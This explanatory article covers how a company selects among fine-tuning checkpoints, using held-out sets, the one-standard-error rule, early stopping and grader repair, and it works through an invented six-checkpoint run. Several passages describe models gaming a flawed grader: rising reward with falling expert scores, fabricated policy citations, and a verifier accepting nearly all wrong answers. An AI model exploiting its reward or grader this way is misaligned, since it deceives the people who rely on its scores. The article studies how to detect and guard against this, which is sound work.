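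The 34 contests scored by accuracy showed little sign of overfitting to the public set, even though one had more than 35,000 submissions. In most of them, the average gap between public and private scores was within 2 percentage points, and either score was equally likely to be higher. The gaps were usually small even among the top 10% of submissions.

Part of the explanation may apply to customers too. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use held-out data only to check for a clear improvement are in effect following the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) proves that overfitting is milder when the models make similar predictions, which is the √(1 − ρ) effect again. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied smaller searches and found no harm from over-tuning settings on validation data in about 60% of them.

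However, customers can't use test sets as large as those in the contests. In the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, the public sets ranged from about 3,000 examples to more than 500,000. At 3,000 examples and 70% accuracy, the standard error is only 0.8 points, so chance has little effect on the scores. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 examples to protect against overfitting from reuse, but OpenAI accepted at most 1,000 in a validation file.

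Roelofs and colleagues set aside five contests with unusually large gaps as special cases. Three of them had a public or private set of only 90, 100 or 209 examples. Fine-tuning customers often have sets of about that size, so these exceptions may be a better guide for them than the other contests.

A fourth exception had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. A similar problem arises when a customer takes 200 prompts from ten policy documents, 20 from each. If results on prompts from the same document have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 prompts are only as informative as about 70 independent ones. Adding prompts from ten more documents would help more than adding 20 more prompts from each of the original ten.

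In the fifth, the public and private sets were not random samples of the same data. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that such mismatches may be a more pressing problem than reuse. A customer has the same problem when the selection set doesn't resemble real traffic, and none of the formulas above account for that.

### Reuse with language models

Hu and Tang tested the reuse of evaluation sets closer in size to a customer's. In their main experiment, a Qwen model revised its own instructions for up to 20 rounds. In each round it wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed selection set. Hu and Tang then tested the final instructions on 600 questions that had not been used in the process.

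The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with a selection set of 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The larger set also led to better instructions on a question-classification task, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. It didn't lead to better instructions on school mathematics, where there was little to gain.

The problem persisted when Hu and Tang gave GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts, a starting prompt that was already strong. With 16 validation questions, GEPA reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. A customer whose base model already does the task well should also be wary of a large improvement on a few prompts.

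Stricter rules for accepting a change did not help in these experiments. On the classification task, requiring a statistically significant improvement reduced the real gain by 7.4 points for one model and 12.3 for another, because the program rejected many good changes. Choosing on half of the questions and confirming on the other half did no better than keeping the highest scorer. The Ladder's margin is less strict than a 5% significance test, but these results suggest that a rule can keep the reported score accurate and still lead to a worse model.

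Hu and Tang measured the gain more accurately by scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 separate questions that the program had never used for selection. The average bias disappeared, and the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many real gains, and they estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred unused questions.

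## A worked choice among six checkpoints

The run in this section and its scores are invented. A company is fine-tuning a model on the security-questionnaire task. The grader checks the label and uses a language model to rate the explanation. The job lasts 120 steps and saves a checkpoint every 20.

### What the company settles before training

The company holds back 500 questions, 200 as a selection set and 300 as a final test set. It splits the questions by policy document, so that no document supplies questions to more than one of the selection, test and training sets. It also uses the selection set as the service's validation file, so the grader and the experts score answers to the same questions. It never uploads the test set.

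The independent score is the share of answers that a security expert would send to a client unchanged. Experts see the answers in random order, without step numbers or grader scores. They pass 110 of the base model's 200 answers, a score of 0.55.

The company then writes down its decision rule:

1. Find the checkpoint with the highest independent score on the selection set.
2. Choose the earliest checkpoint whose score is within one standard error of that one, using the standard error of the paired difference.
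3. Score the chosen checkpoint and the base model once on the final test set.
4. Deploy the checkpoint only if it beats the base model there by at least 5 points and by more than 1.96 standard errors.

Writing the rule first stops the company from adjusting it to suit a checkpoint it already likes. Chang and colleagues took the same precaution in their common-sense runs, fixing the protocol before training and choosing every checkpoint before scoring any of them on the test questions.

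The size of the final test set limits how small a gain the company can reliably detect. If the chosen checkpoint and the base model disagree on a quarter of the questions, a set of 300 questions will detect a true gain of 8 points about 80% of the time. If the company would be happy with a gain of 3 points, it needs a much larger set.

### The scores

| Step | Validation reward | Independent score | Answers passed, of 200 |
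|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Not measured | 0.55 | 110 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 124 |
| 40 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 136 |
| 60 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 142 |
| 80 | 0.85 | 0.715 | 143 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 132 |
| 120 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 116 |

Step 120 has the highest validation reward, so a company would deploy it if it followed the protocol in *PragReST* (2026), which trained models to understand implied meaning. The protocol uses a fresh selection set, removes anything that also appears in the training data, and grades every checkpoint on the same examples. But these precautions don't protect against a flaw in the judge, because the protocol picks the checkpoint with the highest score from the same judge that supplied the training reward.

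The independent score is highest at step 80. The next table compares each of the other checkpoints with step 80, question by question.

| Step | Only step 80 passes | Only this step passes | Step 80's lead (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33 | 14 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 21 | 14 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 60 | 16 | 15 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 22 | 11 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 120 | 38 | 11 | 13.5 | 3.4 |

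Step 80 is clearly better than step 120. The usual check on counts like 38 and 11 is McNemar's test, which Raschka describes in a guide to model evaluation. It excludes the questions on which both checkpoints got the same result and calculates how often a fair coin would split the remaining 49 at least this unevenly, which is about once in 7,000 tries. The company picked step 80 because it scored highest, which makes the result look a little stronger than it is, but chance is a very unlikely explanation even after allowing for all 15 possible pairs of checkpoints.

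The counts for steps 80 and 60 are 16 and 15, so there is no real evidence that either is better. Step 60 is within one standard error of step 80 and step 40 is not, so the rule selects step 60.

### Why take the earlier one

The second part of the company's rule adapts the one-standard-error rule, which Breiman and colleagues proposed in 1984 for choosing the size of a decision tree. Their rule picks the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best score. According to the documentation for *oneSE*, a function in the R package caret, this assumes the models can be ordered from simplest to most complex. Checkpoints can be ordered by how much training they have had. An earlier checkpoint isn't really simpler, but it has had less training against the grader, and so less opportunity to pick up faults that the independent score doesn't cover.

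Yates, Aandahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cross validation for model selection*, note that the original version ignores the error shared by models scored on the same data, so it tends to choose models that are too simple. They correct for this by multiplying the threshold by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is again the correlation between the two models' results. They also mention the standard error of the paired difference as an alternative threshold, and say the two thresholds will often select the same model.

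In the invented run, the standard error of step 80's score is 3.2 points, so the original rule would accept any checkpoint scoring above 0.683. Step 40 scored 0.680 and would have qualified with one more passed item. The correlation between steps 40 and 80 is 0.59, which lowers the corrected threshold to 2.0 points and excludes step 40 by a wider margin. The company's paired threshold is 2.9 points, between the original and corrected thresholds.

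*Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) describes a physics problem where the correction mattered: estimating the number of resonances, or peaks, in a set of measurements. The original rule gave far too few, and the modified rule came close to the true number.

*The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) also provides evidence against preferring the simpler model at all. It tested the original rule on simulated regressions, where the rule was usually better than taking the best score for identifying which variables mattered, but often worse for accurate prediction. Choosing a checkpoint is closer to prediction, since the company wants good answers rather than an explanation. In the same simulations, the estimated standard error could be wrong by 50–100%, but that problem comes from cross-validation, which repeatedly retrains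 models on overlapping data. It shouldn't arise when someone scores finished checkpoints on separate questions.

So the rule probably gives up a little measured quality on average. Here the 95% range for the difference runs from step 80 being 6 points better to step 60 being 5 points better. The company accepts this likely loss because it has evidence of a flaw in its grader, which was clearly doing damage by step 100. With an exact checker and no sign of lost abilities elsewhere, choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint would make more sense.

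The threshold is a convention. If the company had written "not significantly different at the 5% level", the margin for step 40 would have been 5.8 points and the company would have chosen step 40. Requiring stronger evidence that a later checkpoint is better always favours an earlier one.

### The final test

Experts pass 207 of step 60's 300 answers on the final test set, a score of 0.69 with a standard error of about 0.027. The 95% range is roughly 0.64 to 0.74. The score is 2 points below the 0.71 on the selection set, but scores on two separate sets of these sizes would typically differ by about 4 points by chance.

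The base model passes 168 of the same 300 questions, or 0.56. Step 60 passes 57 questions that the base model fails and fails 18 that the base model passes, so the gain is 13 percentage points with a standard error of 2.8. This meets both conditions in the rule, so the company deploys step 60.

If the result had been disappointing, the company might have been tempted to test step 80 on the same 300 questions. That would have turned the final test set into a second selection set.

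### Stopping while the run is in progress

The company scored its checkpoints after the run had finished. It could have saved some training by scoring them as they appeared, with a rule for when to stop. In *Early Stopping*, Prechelt compared three kinds of stopping rule on small neural networks in the 1990s. All three monitor the error on held-out examples and return the weights with the lowest error, however much later the run stops.

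The simplest of them uses generalization loss, the percentage by which the current error exceeds the lowest so far:

GL = 100 × (current error / lowest error − 1)

Training stops when GL passes a chosen threshold. With error defined as 1 minus the independent score, the lowest error in the invented run is 0.285, at step 80. At step 100 the error is 0.34 and GL is 19%, and at step 120 GL is 47%. A threshold of 5%, the highest Prechelt tested, would stop the run at step 100 and skip the last 20 steps.

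But 5% of 0.285 is only 1.4 points, or about three questions in 200, so a run still improving could easily trigger the rule by chance. A threshold of 15%, about 4 points, would be safer with this selection set and would still stop the run at step 100.

Prechelt's UP rules stop training when the error has risen at a set number of checks in a row, regardless of the size of the increases. The invented run would stop at step 100 if the rule required one rise and at step 120 if it required two.

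The PQ rules divide GL by a measure of how fast the training error is still falling, because a model making rapid progress may recover from a temporary setback. This reasoning fails under overoptimization. Suppose the company's training reward matches its validation reward, and the company measures progress over the last two checkpoints. The training errors are 0.11 and 0.08, with a mean of 0.095. Prechelt's progress measure is 1000 × (0.095 / 0.08 − 1), or about 188, and dividing the GL of 47 by 188 gives 0.25. The lowest threshold in the comparison was 0.5, so training would continue past step 120. The rule delays stopping because of rapid progress, even though that progress is the model getting better at exploiting the grader.

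None of these rules would stop the run if applied to validation reward instead of the independent score, because validation reward never falls. Fireworks AI advises customers to consider stopping when the reward curve levels off and to suspect the evaluator when the curve declines, but the invented curve keeps rising.

Prechelt compared three kinds of stopping rule across 1,296 training runs and found that none was clearly best. Waiting longer before stopping reduced test error by about 4% on average but took about four times as much training. One error curve had 16 dips before serious overfitting began, so a single bad reading was poor evidence that the best point had passed. The runs trained small supervised networks with a trustworthy error measure, so the fourfold figure may not apply to reinforcement fine-tuning.

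### When expert time is short

Scoring the base model and six checkpoints on 200 questions takes 1,400 expert verdicts, and the final test takes another 600. The company could reduce the 1,400 by first scoring only the base model (0.55), the last checkpoint (0.58) and one from the middle, step 60 (0.71). The last checkpoint barely beats the base model despite a validation reward of 0.92, which is already strong evidence of a bad grader. The company would then score steps 40 and 80, on either side of step 60, and choose step 60 after 1,000 verdicts.

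This works if quality rises to one peak and then falls, which is common but not certain. If the last checkpoint had been well ahead of the other two, the company could reasonably have stopped scoring there.

Another way is to score every model on a few questions, then score only the leaders on the rest. Chen and colleagues use a version of this, called successive halving, to choose training settings, giving many settings a short run and only the promising ones a longer one. Here experts could score all seven models on 50 questions, then the base model and the three best checkpoints on the other 150, which takes 950 verdicts in total. On 50 questions, the standard error of the difference between steps 80 and 120 is about 7 points. The first round would usually eliminate step 120, and if it wrongly eliminated step 60 or 80, the other would probably survive.

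Using the training logs takes even less work. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, rank checkpoints by the recent training reward on the questions where the model was least certain of its answers. They trained three models with up to a billion parameters on school mathematics and tested them on four harder sets of problems. Their method had the highest average score, or tied for it, in 6 of the 12 comparisons. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs, and keeping the last checkpoint came out ahead in two comparisons. The method also needs the probability of each logged answer and relies on the training grader's rewards. It might help a customer with an exact checker decide which checkpoints to test, but it would be a poor guide in the invented run.

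### When the checkpoint is missing

A service that keeps the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward, as OpenAI's did, would have kept steps 80, 100 and 120 and deleted step 60. Luckily for the company, step 80 scored about the same as step 60. If the job had continued to step 140 and reached a validation reward of 0.94 there, the service would have deleted step 80 as well, and the best remaining checkpoint would have been step 100, at 0.66.

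Pausing avoids this on services that allow it. If the company paused at steps 40, 80 and 120, it would have scores of 0.68, 0.715 and 0.58, and its rule would select step 80. It could also have experts score each checkpoint before paying for the next 40 steps.

Customers who run their own training code on Fireworks AI should check the save settings before they start, because by default the service writes no periodic checkpoints from which a job can fully resume. It may still save copies of the weights. These are enough for testing a model, but they leave out the optimizer state, which holds information from past updates, so training restarted from them will not continue exactly as before.

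If a service returns only the finished model, the company can compare training lengths only by running separate jobs. Jobs of 40, 80 and 120 steps take 240 steps in total, twice as many as one 120-step run with checkpoints. Each job also draws different random samples, so a difference between the 40-step and 80-step models may not be due to length. Running the 40-step job first may at least let the company find a serious flaw in the grader before it pays for more training.

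### When to reject every checkpoint

Suppose the independent scores had been 0.54, 0.56, 0.57, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.47, against 0.55 for the base model. Step 60, at 0.57, leads the base model by 2 points. But with 200 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints, the highest of six equally good checkpoints would on average score about 3 points above its true score. Luck alone would be expected to produce a larger lead than this, so the company should keep the base model.

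The rule still allows it to send step 60 to the final test, but the 5-point condition makes success unlikely. Skipping the test saves 600 verdicts and keeps the 300 unused questions for the next attempt.

The company also keeps the base model when every checkpoint beats it on the main score but fails a requirement the company can't compromise on, such as never claiming a certification the client's supplier doesn't hold. An average can hide a few such failures, so the company should list these requirements alongside the rule and check them separately.

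A run can make a model much worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* repeated its experiment from a second starting model, trained on a different mix of right and wrong answers. The flawed checker accepted 80.5% of that model's answers at the start and 98.8% at the end, while the share of correct answers fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. Someone choosing between only those two checkpoints should keep the starting model, but it is wrong more than two-thirds of the time, so they still need a better checker.

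### When to repair the grader

In the main example, the company has a usable model at step 60, and it can deploy that model while it decides whether to train again. That decision depends on how far 0.69 is from what the company needs. If clients need 85% of answers to be right first time, no checkpoint from this run would be good enough, because stopping early only preserves the gains the model made before it learned to exploit the grader.

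The 38 questions that step 80 passes and step 120 fails are the best place to look for the fault. Suppose that on 29 of them, step 120 confidently cites a policy on a topic the document doesn't cover. The company could change the grader so that an explanation scores zero unless the passage it cites appears in the document and supports the label.

The team can test the repaired grader on answers it already has. The grader should score step 80's answers above step 120's, and it should agree with the experts on most of the 49 questions where those two checkpoints differ. If it still scores step 120 higher, another training run would probably fail in the same way. This test takes a few hundred gradings and no training. A grader should at least pass it, but the next model may still learn to exploit a different flaw.

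The new run should start from the base model, because step 120 already uses the false citations often and step 60 may have begun to. AWS recommends keeping the evaluation fixed while changing the reward or the data, and making one change at a time, with 25 to 50 training steps to judge each. Following this advice, the company would have experts score the new run at about step 40 and compare the result with the old run's score of 0.68 at step 40.

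The company has now used the selection questions to redesign the grader and has also used its final test set. Before the new run starts, it needs new questions for the final test, and preferably some for selection, drawn from documents it hasn't used.
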